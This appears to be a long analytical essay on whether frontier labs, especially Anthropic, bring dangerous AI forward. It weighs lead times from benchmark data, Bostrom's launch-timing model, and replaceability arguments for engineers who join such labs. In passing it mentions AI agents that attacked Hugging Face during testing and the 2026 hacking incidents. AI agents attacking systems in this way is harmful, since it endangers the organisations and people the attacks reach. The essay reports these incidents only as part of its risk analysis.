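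The investor's argument is a persuasive defense of the investment but does little to defend the company. If venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, this investor barely accelerated AI by investing, but Anthropic may still have accelerated it a great deal. To defend the company in the same way, one would have to show that somebody else would have founded a similar lab, or that its staff would have sped up AI just as much at OpenAI.

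The second of these is quite plausible for the early years. Anthropic's founders included some of the people most responsible for GPT-3, so their departure may even have slowed OpenAI for a while. But a company with several serious competitors loses more from every delay. One forum writer who has criticised Anthropic points out that this pressure makes even a company that cares nothing about catastrophe more willing to release products with ordinary bugs and security holes. With so few companies at the frontier, one more adds noticeably to the pressure.

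### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public that year. In March 2023, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, and had begun offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish its capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress.

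This is the clearest case of a lab giving up an advantage to avoid induced acceleration. If Anthropic had launched a free chatbot in the summer of 2022, the boom might have begun a few months earlier, and Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, might have had the famous product. But the delay could have postponed the boom only until OpenAI launched ChatGPT. An earlier Claude also might not have caused a boom. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 without causing one, so a Claude sold only to software developers might have attracted little notice.

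The delay didn't reduce direct acceleration much, because Anthropic had already trained the model and its researchers could learn from it. The delay is also weaker evidence of what the company would do today, when holding back a model would cost it far more revenue.

### From following the frontier to pushing it

In April 2023, a month after that explanation, a summary of Anthropic's investor pitch leaked. The company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available. Later that year, it offered a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024, it released an early tool that let Claude operate a computer. The essay describes this direction as worrying but concedes that none of these releases was a major advance on the state of the art, so one could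 argue that Anthropic was still keeping to its early commitments.

Benchmark scores suggest that Anthropic had taken the lead by then. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it that June and kept it for 84 days. This record fits Zarkesh's account of a company that gradually became comfortable with leading.

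Many of the staff who work on capabilities at safety-minded labs believe their work makes the world safer. According to *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, dozens of people do this work at Anthropic because they want it at the frontier, though they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are wrong. A commenter replying to him repeated hearsay that Anthropic held back its newer models until OpenAI moved ahead.

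The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This industry-wide speedup came just after Anthropic took the lead, and a critic might also cite that timing against the company. But Epoch AI connects the change with models that reason step by step and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning models. The forum writer who described the pressure on OpenAI wasn't aware of Anthropic revealing much about such models until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the approach widely known. Fiercer competition may have encouraged everyone to adopt it faster, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that.

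### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic now uses Claude to help build its successors, and so could accelerate AI in a new way. A leading lab's better model helps it make the next one sooner, but this need not lengthen its lead in calendar time. If two labs follow the same path seven weeks apart, each working at a speed set by its own best model, then whenever the leader speeds up, the follower does the same seven weeks later. The follower stays seven weeks behind, though the gap in ability widens because the leader gets more done in seven weeks than it used to.

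At 15 index points a year, a seven-week lead equals about two points. If AI tripled the pace of research, the same lead would equal about six. The larger gap would matter a great deal for who wins a conflict, but removing the leader would still delay any given level of AI by only seven weeks.

The leading lab's lead in time grows if it gains more from automation than its follower does, for instance because it has more chips to run AI researchers on. If the leader sells its model, other companies speed up too, since their programmers can use it to write code, as they can with Claude. A lab that kept such a model to itself would avoid helping its rivals but might pull further ahead of them.

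The same forum writer thinks Anthropic's work on automated research shortens the time to powerful AI "at least a little", though not by much, because other companies are already trying to do the same. The writer worries more that a respected company openly seeking a lasting advantage from self-improving AI could convince more companies and governments that they must race for it too, and with more hostility. In the formula, that damage would belong under Δh or the race risk, even if it didn't change when powerful AI arrives.

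### What if the leader vanished?

These episodes leave the size of *a* very uncertain, but the gap between the leading lab and the runner-up puts a limit on the direct part. If the leading lab disappeared and nothing else changed, the frontier would fall back to the runner-up. Suppose the leader reaches some level of ability on 1 March, and the first rival passes that level on 19 April. Without the leader, the world would have waited until about 19 April for AI that good, so the leader directly accelerated AI by about seven weeks.

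In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that no model since GPT-4 had matched its 352-day lead, which began in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

The total time by which a lab has brought AI forward isn't the sum of its leads at each capability level. If a lab reaches five successive levels seven weeks before anyone else, it has brought AI forward by seven weeks, not 35, because without it the whole timetable would have been seven weeks later.

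The figure needs some correction even as a measure of direct effects, because it describes models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for at least 194 consecutive days, or more than six months. A rival may have passed o1-mini before anyone passed o1, so OpenAI's absence could have delayed AI of o1-mini's standard by six months at most. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. Several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored differences within the margin of error. Finally, the index ranks models that outsiders can test, so it would understate the importance of a lab with a much better private model.

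Removing more companies gives a larger estimate. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That is a rough limit on how far the frontier would fall back if every company with closed models disappeared. However, the average gap was 8 points, which open models would need more than six months to close at 15 points a year. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Neither figure measures the effect of one lab, but a critic who claims that Anthropic alone has directly brought AI forward by a year would have to explain why whole groups of followers trail by less than that on average.

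The runner-up method could still underestimate a lab's total effect, because it assumes that rivals would have moved just as fast without the lab. Those rivals may have copied its ideas or raised money by pointing to its success. If competing with Anthropic made the other labs 5 percent faster over five years, they would reach the same point three months sooner. That change would be too small to see in the data, because the pace of the whole field nearly doubled in 2024. The same problem affects the figures for open and Chinese models, whose developers learn a lot from the leading labs.

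The method could also overstate the effect, because much of Anthropic's staff, money and computing power would otherwise have gone to its rivals and strengthened the runner-up. If those resources would have closed half of a seven-week lead, the direct effect would be three and a half weeks.

People tend to choose the correction that supports their view. Defenders stress that Anthropic's staff would have worked elsewhere, and critics that the company spurred its rivals on. Both are probably right, but the second effect is harder to limit because rivals that increase their budgets in response can keep spending more for years, even after they overtake Anthropic.

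### What the months do to the verdict

With the other baseline values unchanged, the formula gives these results:

| Months by which the lab brings dangerous AI forward | What that would correspond to | Lab's total effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rivals would have done everything just as soon | +0.86 points |
| 1.6 | The median lead since GPT-4 | +0.55 points |
| 3 | The baseline, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84 days | +0.28 points |
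| 4 | The average lag of open-weight models in 2026 | +0.09 points |
| 4.5 | Break-even | About zero |
| 6 | Slightly less than OpenAI's run with o1-mini and o1 | −0.29 points |

If a lab brings advanced AI forward only by a typical direct lead, its expected value stays well above zero. If it also makes rivals 5 percent faster, that adds three months and brings the total acceleration to 4.6 months, just past break-even. Whether the lab's expected value is positive can therefore depend on a small speedup among rivals that nobody can measure.

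The estimates for ChatGPT have a similar range. Christiano's one to four weeks would offset little of the benefit of a lab like the one in the baseline, while sixteen weeks, the top of the critic's range, would offset most of it. The two agreed on most of the facts but differed mainly on how much extra investment speeds up research and how much harder companies race once the public is watching.

The break-even point also depends on the safety benefits. If they were half as large as in the baseline, the lab would break even at about two months of acceleration instead of four and a half. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's safety research has achieved much can therefore condemn the company without believing that it accelerated AI by years.

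### Why the past is a poor guide to staying now

Suppose a lab has already brought dangerous AI forward by four and a half months and will bring it forward another month and a half if it continues. The formula gives −0.29 points if we count all six months. If we count only the month and a half that leaving would prevent, and the lab's safety benefits are all still to come, it gives about +0.57 points.

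Some of the biggest effects could only happen once. Before ChatGPT, Google's leaders did not believe that a giant language model deserved the company's full effort, so a demonstration could change their minds, but they no longer need persuading. By June 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 points and OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If either model had disappeared that month, frontier capabilities would have barely changed.

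The more a lab accelerated AI by creating determined rivals, the less its departure may achieve today, because those rivals will continue without it. This is an uncomfortable defence for a lab to use, since its reason for staying in the race is partly that it helped start it. The argument is still correct for the lab's next decision. The forum writer who discussed automated research reasons this way. The writer remains angry about Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, which the writer thinks probably shortened the time to powerful AI significantly, but doesn't regard that history as decisive when judging Anthropic's current strategy.

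The record is more useful as evidence about judgement, since Amodei's plan for OpenAI to get ahead and then hold its models back failed. When a lab now says it must lead in automated research to use its lead responsibly, a sceptic can fairly ask who will decide when the lead is large enough to slow down, and whether competitors or investors could overrule them.

Past restraint could also lead us to underestimate how much a lab will speed up AI in the future. A lab that barely sped up AI while it was small and followed others may do so much more once it has the best models, the most customers and AI that does its research. If such a lab had brought dangerous AI forward by only one month so far but would bring it forward by another five months by continuing, the formula would give about −0.10 points for continuing, even though the lab had done more good than harm until then.

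## How much harm or good does earlier AI do?

Accelerating AI by a few months matters only through k, the race risk that each month of acceleration adds. In the baseline, k was 0.2 percentage points. With race risk at 30 percent, a month of preparation therefore removes 1/150 of the remaining risk, or about 8 percent over a year. People who think earlier AI is harmless or good either dispute that value of k or count benefits that it leaves out.

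A lab that brings dangerous AI forward by a month gives everyone a month less to prepare. Safety researchers lose a month of experiments. The effect on institutions depends on timing. Losing a month makes little difference to a treaty that needs three years of talks, but if dangerous AI arrives just before a law would have taken effect, the law's entire benefit is lost. Suppose a law would cut the risk by three points and is equally likely to take effect in any of the next 60 months. Losing one month then raises the risk by 3 ÷ 60, or 0.05 points, on average.

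Public understanding of AI depends more on events than on the passage of time. Years of abstract warnings had not led the heads of the leading labs to ask for common limits, but they did so within months of the hacking incidents of summer 2026. A lab that holds back a capable but not yet dangerous model may therefore also delay public understanding. This is a reason to show people such models early, but not to develop dangerous ones sooner.

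### Why a month near the end may be worth more

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the period before anyone can build AGI from the period between then and its full deployment. In the first period, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. In the second, they can study it directly, test it in confinement and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when the second period begins, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

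The yearly rates below come from one of his scenarios. The last column converts each rate into the effect of a single month, starting from a risk of 30 percent.

| Stage | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Effect of one month |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 percent | 0.13 points |
| First three and a half months with AGI | 70 percent | 2.9 points |
| The following year | 25 percent | 0.7 points |
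| The five years after that | 5 percent | 0.13 points |
| Later | 2 percent | 0.05 points |

At these rates, a month of work at the start of the windfall achieves as much as almost two years of earlier work. Bostrom chose the numbers for illustration and nobody has measured them, but the pattern is plausible, and it helps the labs' case. Three months of acceleration today would raise the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If the leading lab later spent a seven-week lead entirely on safety, it would cut the risk from 30 percent to about 25.5 percent.

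That defence works only if the lab has a lead when it matters and is willing to use it to pause. If a lab speeds up research today without affecting how long anyone pauses later, the months lost are less valuable than those lost when it provokes its rivals into a race in which nobody dares to pause. This is another reason to worry more about induced acceleration than about direct acceleration.

The windfall may also be smaller than Bostrom assumes, because in his model a catastrophe can happen only at launch. Systems can also do harm during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Researchers studying a much more capable system would face that danger every day, along with the risk that someone steals it. Bostrom thinks the world may become more dangerous around that time, for instance if weaker AI helps people make bioweapons, and he cites this as a reason to keep the final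 pause short.

### Would slowing down now cause a jump later?

An overhang is a stock of chips and better algorithms that developers could use to train stronger AI but are not yet using. If a pause stops large training runs while chip production and research continue, developers can leap ahead when the pause ends. Bostrom warns that such a leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have less time to adapt to weaker systems. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous AI, and no government can then control that AI.

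Whether an overhang makes a pause harmful depends on how much the overhang shortens the late stage of AI development, when safety work reduces risk fastest. Suppose this stage would normally last a year and safety work would remove 25 percent of the remaining risk, lowering it from 30 percent to 22.5 percent. Suppose also that a two-year pause before the stage removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the overhang then shortens the stage to four months, the final risk is 24.6 percent, so the pause does harm even though dangerous AI arrives 16 months later. If the stage still lasts nine months, the final risk is 21.8 percent and the pause helps. The break-even length is just under eight months.

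Governments could limit the rapid catch-up after a pause by raising the permitted size of training runs gradually instead of ending the pause all at once. They could also restrict chip production and research on algorithms, though that would require a much more intrusive treaty. Even without such limits, a long pause that investors expected to last would shrink AI companies' chip orders, which are largely why chip makers build factories. The overhang argument is also weak against a short pause close to the dangerous stage, because unused hardware has less time to accumulate.

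The argument has another weakness as a defence of the labs. Worry about an overhang is a reason to use existing chips but not to make the chip industry grow faster, and a lab that raises billions of dollars to buy chips does both. Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* argued that we probably shouldn't celebrate advances in computer hardware, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on the book.

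### What a month of delay costs people alive today

Bostrom's case for speed starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. That is about 5 million a month, out of some 8 billion. Suppose that AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people alive today count. A month's delay then pays for itself if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least:

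5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000625, or about 0.06 percentage points

The baseline k, 0.2 points a month, is more than three times the break-even value. At that rate, each month of delay would prevent 16 million expected deaths from extinction and lead to 5 million more from other causes. So even on very generous assumptions about medicine, someone who accepts the baseline should want AI to come later.

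The threshold moves when the assumptions do:

- **The chance that AI goes well.** Delay costs lives only if the AI would have saved them. With a 70 percent chance of that, the threshold falls to 0.04 points.
- **Years of life.** If AI could make old people young again, counting years would change little, because an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child. If it gave the people it saved only ten more years, while extinction cost the average person 40, the threshold would fall to about 0.016 points.
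- **Doubts about the medical promise.** If AI prevented one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.006 points. A slow rollout would lower it much less, since every stage of the rollout would also come a month later.
- **Benefits besides medicine.** These push the other way. If AI doubled the quality of everyone's life without lengthening it, people with 40 years left would lose the equivalent of 80 present years in an extinction and one present month in a month's delay. The threshold would be 0.10 points.

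Some people conclude that labs do more good than harm for people alive today. In one forum discussion, a defender of faster development argued that many people's parents could die waiting for treatments that AI would have produced. This argument only works if the risk from AI is low or delay would barely reduce it. If each month of preparation removes one 150th of the risk, delay causes more deaths than it prevents among people alive today once the risk is below about 9 percent. At 1 percent, it causes more than nine times as many as it prevents. Somebody who puts the risk at 30 percent could also favour speed if safety work removes only 1 percent of that risk a year, or 0.025 percentage points a month.

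This position is coherent, and calling it reckless doesn't refute it. But its supporters make a claim about safety research that few people inside the labs seem to share. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lab can't justify building dangerous AI sooner by pointing to the needs of the sick. Another participant in the same discussion asked who had given AI companies the right to risk 8 billion lives, which estimates of k can't answer.

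### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without it. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk is then 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

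These startling figures come from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety improves. The best wait, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

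In the baseline, race risk starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.002 a month, which gives an r of 0.08. The formula then gives a best wait of about three and a quarter years, by which time the risk has fallen to 0.23. Bostrom's method therefore favours delay for anyone who accepts the baseline.

It also overstates the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are unlikely to die for decades. With a realistic death rate, the best delay would be longer.

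Bostrom's results vary a great deal with the inputs. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, he would launch immediately at a risk of 5 percent, wait eight months at 20 percent and wait more than nine years at 50 percent. The longest waits come when safety progress is slow but still worth waiting for. Bostrom says his further refinements don't overturn the basic result, but they change the best launch time greatly in some cases. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching at once is best if a risk of 50 percent falls by 1 percent a year. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years, but if AI also doubles the quality of life, launching at once is best again. If extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best wait is about four years.

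Adding the safety windfall produces his best-known advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away, launching today would carry a 20 percent risk and safety work follows the rates in the earlier table, the best plan is to skip the five years if possible, then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. The risk at launch is then about 10.5 percent, compared with 15.5 percent if developers take the full five years and launch without a pause, and 20 percent if they hurry and don't pause. A lab can hurry on its own, but its ability to pause depends partly on its rivals, so hurrying without pausing could leave it worse off than ignoring the advice. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best launch date is about two years later than the default, even with the windfall.

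Bostrom adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Critics still took the analysis as a case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI might keep him from reaching 65.

### Do present people care only about their own years?

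In the comments under the paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a better one. He added that people care about their ageing parents as well as their children, which is a reason to develop AI sooner.

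Another commenter, cousin_it, thought Bostrom had left out an outcome worse than death, in which a few powerful people control AI and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. If delay makes that outcome less likely, counting only deaths understates the value of delay. A third commenter suggested freezing people when they die, so that later medicine might revive them, to get some of the benefit without risking everyone's life. Bostrom agreed that progress in freezing or in ordinary anti-ageing medicine would justify a slower schedule, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

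The sharpest dispute was about future generations. A commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. He thought practically any politician would regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. Another participant cited a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. These replies show that most people give future generations limited weight, but habryka's argument requires only that future generations have some weight.

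Giving future people even a little weight lowers the threshold for delay. If extinction would also prevent 792 billion future lives, a hundred times as many lives are at stake, and the threshold for a month's delay falls from 0.06 points to 0.0006. Some defenders of speed reject this reasoning because, with enough possible people in the future, everyone alive today would count for almost nothing. They also doubt that anyone can predict the effects of a decision so far ahead. Both objections are compatible with giving future people some weight, and each doubling of the lives at stake halves the threshold.

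Counting future people doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those other dangers against the risk of launching AI. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. If other threats carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a month's delay would add about 0.008 percentage points of extinction risk, still far below the baseline k. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the launch date to a few executives.

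### What this does to the verdict on a lab

With three months of acceleration and the other baseline values unchanged, the lab's effect depends on k as follows:

| Race risk added by each month of acceleration | What might justify the figure | Lab's total effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 points | Earlier AI prevents a dangerous overhang | +1.14 points |
| 0 | Delay makes no difference to safety | +0.86 points |
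| 0.13 points | Bostrom's rate before AGI exists | +0.48 points |
| 0.2 points | The baseline | +0.28 points |
| 0.3 points | Break-even | About zero |
| 0.7 points | Bostrom's rate in the year after the windfall | −1.15 points |

When k is negative, speeding up AI is a benefit, so critics who complain that the lab did this are describing a point in its favor. A defender who relies on this should explain which later months the lab's speed makes safer, since the overhang argument works only if progress near the dangerous stage would otherwise be much faster.

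Counting the lives that earlier AI might save only slightly raises the value of k at which a lab breaks even. Three months of acceleration could save 15 million people if AI ended all deaths. After allowing for the chance of a halt or a catastrophe, that is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points. This raises the break-even value of k from 0.30 to 0.34, so people who expect k to be well above that would still expect the lab to do more harm than good.

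## What is the right counterfactual for one employee?

A software engineer who fears advanced AI may still join a frontier lab, reasoning that someone else will take the job if she doesn't. Labs defend themselves with much the same argument, but hers depends on different facts, such as how many people could do the job, how well they would do it and what else she could do with her time. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for half a century, often using weapons research as the example.

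The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined a young chemist called George who can't find work. George is in poor health and has small children, and the family is suffering because his wife has to work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man says the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins, and that the job would otherwise go to someone without George's scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

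A utilitarian, who judges acts only by the good and harm that result, would tell George to accept and would think the answer obvious. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. He also thought utilitarians couldn't avoid telling George to accept by pointing to his guilt or the example he would set. If taking the job is for the best, George's guilt is irrational, and a consistent utilitarian can't give it much weight. Hardly anyone would follow his example, because he isn't a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

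George would do less harm in the job than his replacement. Most people offered capabilities work at a frontier lab can't say the same, because the lab chose them expecting them to do it better than the next candidate.

### Glover's weapons scientist

Jonathan Glover discussed a similar scientist in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), which *Etyka* published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He found that the excuse is very hard for anyone who cares mainly about consequences to refute. It would also excuse a hired killer, since someone else will always take that job too.

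A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejected it, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but this scientist proposes only to take a job that an equally qualified person would take if he refused. If we describe his situation fully, the question has the same answer as asking what difference he makes by himself.

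Glover thought it more promising to look for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not have chosen. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working as slowly as possible would do less damage than working hard, but it requires constant deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of a life. Glover also described spirals, in which small effects feed on themselves, as when each person who sells a falling currency makes others more likely to sell.

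He admitted that such effects aren't always decisive. If an obscure scientist has a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, taking the job might be better on balance. George's position is close to this, but a machine learning engineer with several offers is in a very different one.

Glover also considered people who say their part is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The bandits later start to feel that this is wrong, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that when harm builds up by degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice. He called this the principle of divisibility.

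If bringing AI forward is harmful, it is harm of this kind. Suppose 1,000 engineers together bring dangerous AI forward by three months, as in the baseline for a lab. Each engineer's share is a little over two hours. At the baseline rate of 0.2 percentage points a month, this share adds 0.0006 percentage points to the race risk, or about 48,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction.

In *Making No Difference* (2019), notes from a Pomona College ethics class, a student doubts Glover's principle because everyone in Los Angeles adds to the city's smog, but each person adds so little that it is unclear whether anyone does wrong. That may be true of smog, but it is much less convincing when one person's share is thousands of expected deaths. Higher stakes also raise the value of good work. If 200 safety researchers together produce the baseline's half-point reduction in race risk, each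 one's share is about 200,000 lives.

### MacAskill's subtraction

These shares don't account for replacement. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) considered a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person might take it and save nine, so she would save only one more life a week by accepting. He argued that she would usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of her salary, because the person who would otherwise hold that job would probably donate very little.

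MacAskill extended the argument to jobs that many people consider wrong. An engineer at a petrochemical company contributes to carbon emissions, which slightly harm everyone. But if her replacement would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill didn't defend working as a hit man or a drug dealer.

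MacAskill also had an answer to Williams. Unlike George, who has a deep commitment against chemical weapons, many graduates have formed no such commitment against the jobs open to them. Others may have misunderstood what their commitment requires. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but he used his earnings to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than refusing the work would have.

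The petrochemical example applies well to AI because human extinction, like climate change, would harm everyone, so the engineer and her replacement put the same people at risk. But the argument works only if the replacement would do at least as much harm. MacAskill himself gave a reason to doubt this when he observed that controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people want them. If this reluctance raises wages, refusals already affect what companies can afford to do, and an employer may not replace everyone who refuses.

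### The retreat from replaceability

Two years later, 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill had co-founded, backed away from the strong version of the argument. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) pointed out that replaceability makes a person's true effect smaller than it looks, but nobody knows by how much. If the true effect is half the apparent one, a job that appears to do a lot of harm could still do a lot.

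The post gave three reasons why the reduction might be small. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it chose is probably better than the runner-up, perhaps by a wide margin. And if it would have hired the runner-up, that person is now free to work somewhere else. If there is only a 50 percent chance that Sophie's charity would find someone else, the expected difference she makes rises from one life a week to 5.5. If the charity would certainly find someone, but Sophie's arrival frees that person to save six lives a week at another charity, the difference is seven.

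80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view of replaceability. It had partly defended harmful jobs by arguing that the worker was replaceable, and it feared that the same reasoning had discouraged people from joining organisations that do a lot of good.

People debating AI now often make a more careful version of the argument, that a lab is better off with a worried employee than with someone who doesn't care. A writer who advises software engineers never to work at frontier labs says this rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the applicant would be no better than the next engineer at making AI more capable. The writer concedes that this may be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on the applicant being mediocre at the job.

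Another assumption is that the applicant would noticeably improve safety. The writer asks how, and thinks most safety work at the labs either enables them to keep building stronger models or gives them an excuse to. The last assumption is that the applicant could do nothing more useful elsewhere. The writer calls this an avoidable mistake, because many policymakers are privately worried and a crisis could change policy quickly. Anyone who can get a research job at a frontier lab can probably also do good research somewhere else.

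The assumptions about capabilities and safety are hard to combine, because the applicant has to be ordinary at making AI powerful but unusually good at making it safe. That could easily be true of someone applying for a safety job, but it is much less likely for an engineer on a training team, whose concern about the danger may have little effect on the code she writes.

### A formula for one job

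These arguments fit into a short formula. If the applicant takes the job, the world gets the value of her work there, x. If she declines, it gets the value of her best alternative, z. Let f be the chance that the lab would fill the post without her, and y the value of the replacement's work in it. If she takes the job, that person does something else instead, worth u. The difference she makes by accepting is:

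**x − f·y + f·u − z**

The examples below measure good and harm to the world in arbitrary points. They are illustrative and don't describe any actual job.

| | Capabilities engineer | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her work in the post (x) | −10 | +5 |
| Value of the replacement's work there (y) | −9 | +3 |
| Chance that the lab would fill the post (f) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of the displaced person's other work (u) | 0 or −9 | 0 |
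| Value of her best alternative (z) | +1 | +2 or +4 |

If the person the engineer displaces does neutral work, such as writing accounting software, the result of her accepting is:

−10 + (0.8 × 9) + 0 − 1 = −3.8

If that person joins a rival lab and does as much harm there, the result is:

−10 + (0.8 × 9) − (0.8 × 9) − 1 = −11

This is the same result as if the lab could not have filled the post. The engineer is right that someone else would probably have done the work, but when she takes the job, that person does the same work for a competitor instead, and the industry ends up with one more engineer.

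Even if the lab were certain to replace her and the person she displaced did neutral work, accepting would be 2 points worse than declining, because she would do the harmful work slightly better than the replacement and would give up something useful. George's colleague avoided this problem by claiming that the replacement would do more harm than George.

The formula also applies to MacAskill's argument for donating. To offset the harm, the engineer's donations would have to do more good than those she would have made in her other job, by 3.8 points in the milder case and 11 in the worse one.

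In practice, the person she displaces may take a rival's job that a third person would have had, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the iteration effect. Suppose that the lab jobs further along the chain have the same y and f, and that each displaced engineer has a 50 percent chance of taking one and otherwise does neutral work. If v is the net effect of a displaced engineer taking another lab job, then:

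v = −9 + (0.8 × 9) + (0.8 × 0.5 × v), so v = −3

Only half of the displaced engineers take such a job, so u is −1.5 and the total for the original engineer is −5. If all of them stay in the industry, the total is −11 however long the chain is, because the chain ends only when someone fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

For the safety researcher, accepting is worth 5 − 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 if her best alternative is worth 2. If the alternative is worth 4, accepting is worth −0.5, even though she would do good work at the lab and do it better than anyone else available. She should accept only if the alternative is worth less than 3.5. That threshold rises to 4.5 if the person she displaces would do 2 points of good elsewhere, so she should then take the job even if her alternative is worth 4.

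People often neglect what else they could do because it doesn't appear in the job offer. Carlsmith considered this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and that this was also the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic. A commenter complained that he had ignored the obvious option of opposing the AI companies from outside, and thought he could be highly effective as a lobbyist or diplomat working for a treaty.

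### Would the lab fill the post?

The chance of replacement, f, depends on how the lab hires. If it has ten posts and fifty applicants of almost equal ability, f is close to 1 and the replacement's work is worth nearly as much as the applicant's. If it hires everyone who meets its standard, a successful applicant displaces no one and f is zero. If it has a fixed salary budget, f is somewhere in between, because the money it saves when one person declines may pay part of another's salary.

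Wages connect these cases. When a qualified engineer refuses to work for frontier labs, they have to pay slightly more to attract others. Higher pay brings in more candidates but also leads the labs to offer fewer jobs. Suppose a 1 percent rise in pay attracts 2 percent more qualified people and reduces the number of jobs by 0.5 percent. Then:

f = 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

If talent is so scarce that the same rise attracts only 0.5 percent more people, f is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. It also matters where the newcomers come from. If one lab's higher pay mainly attracts engineers from rival labs, those engineers' work would have been about as harmful had they stayed, so u is close to y.

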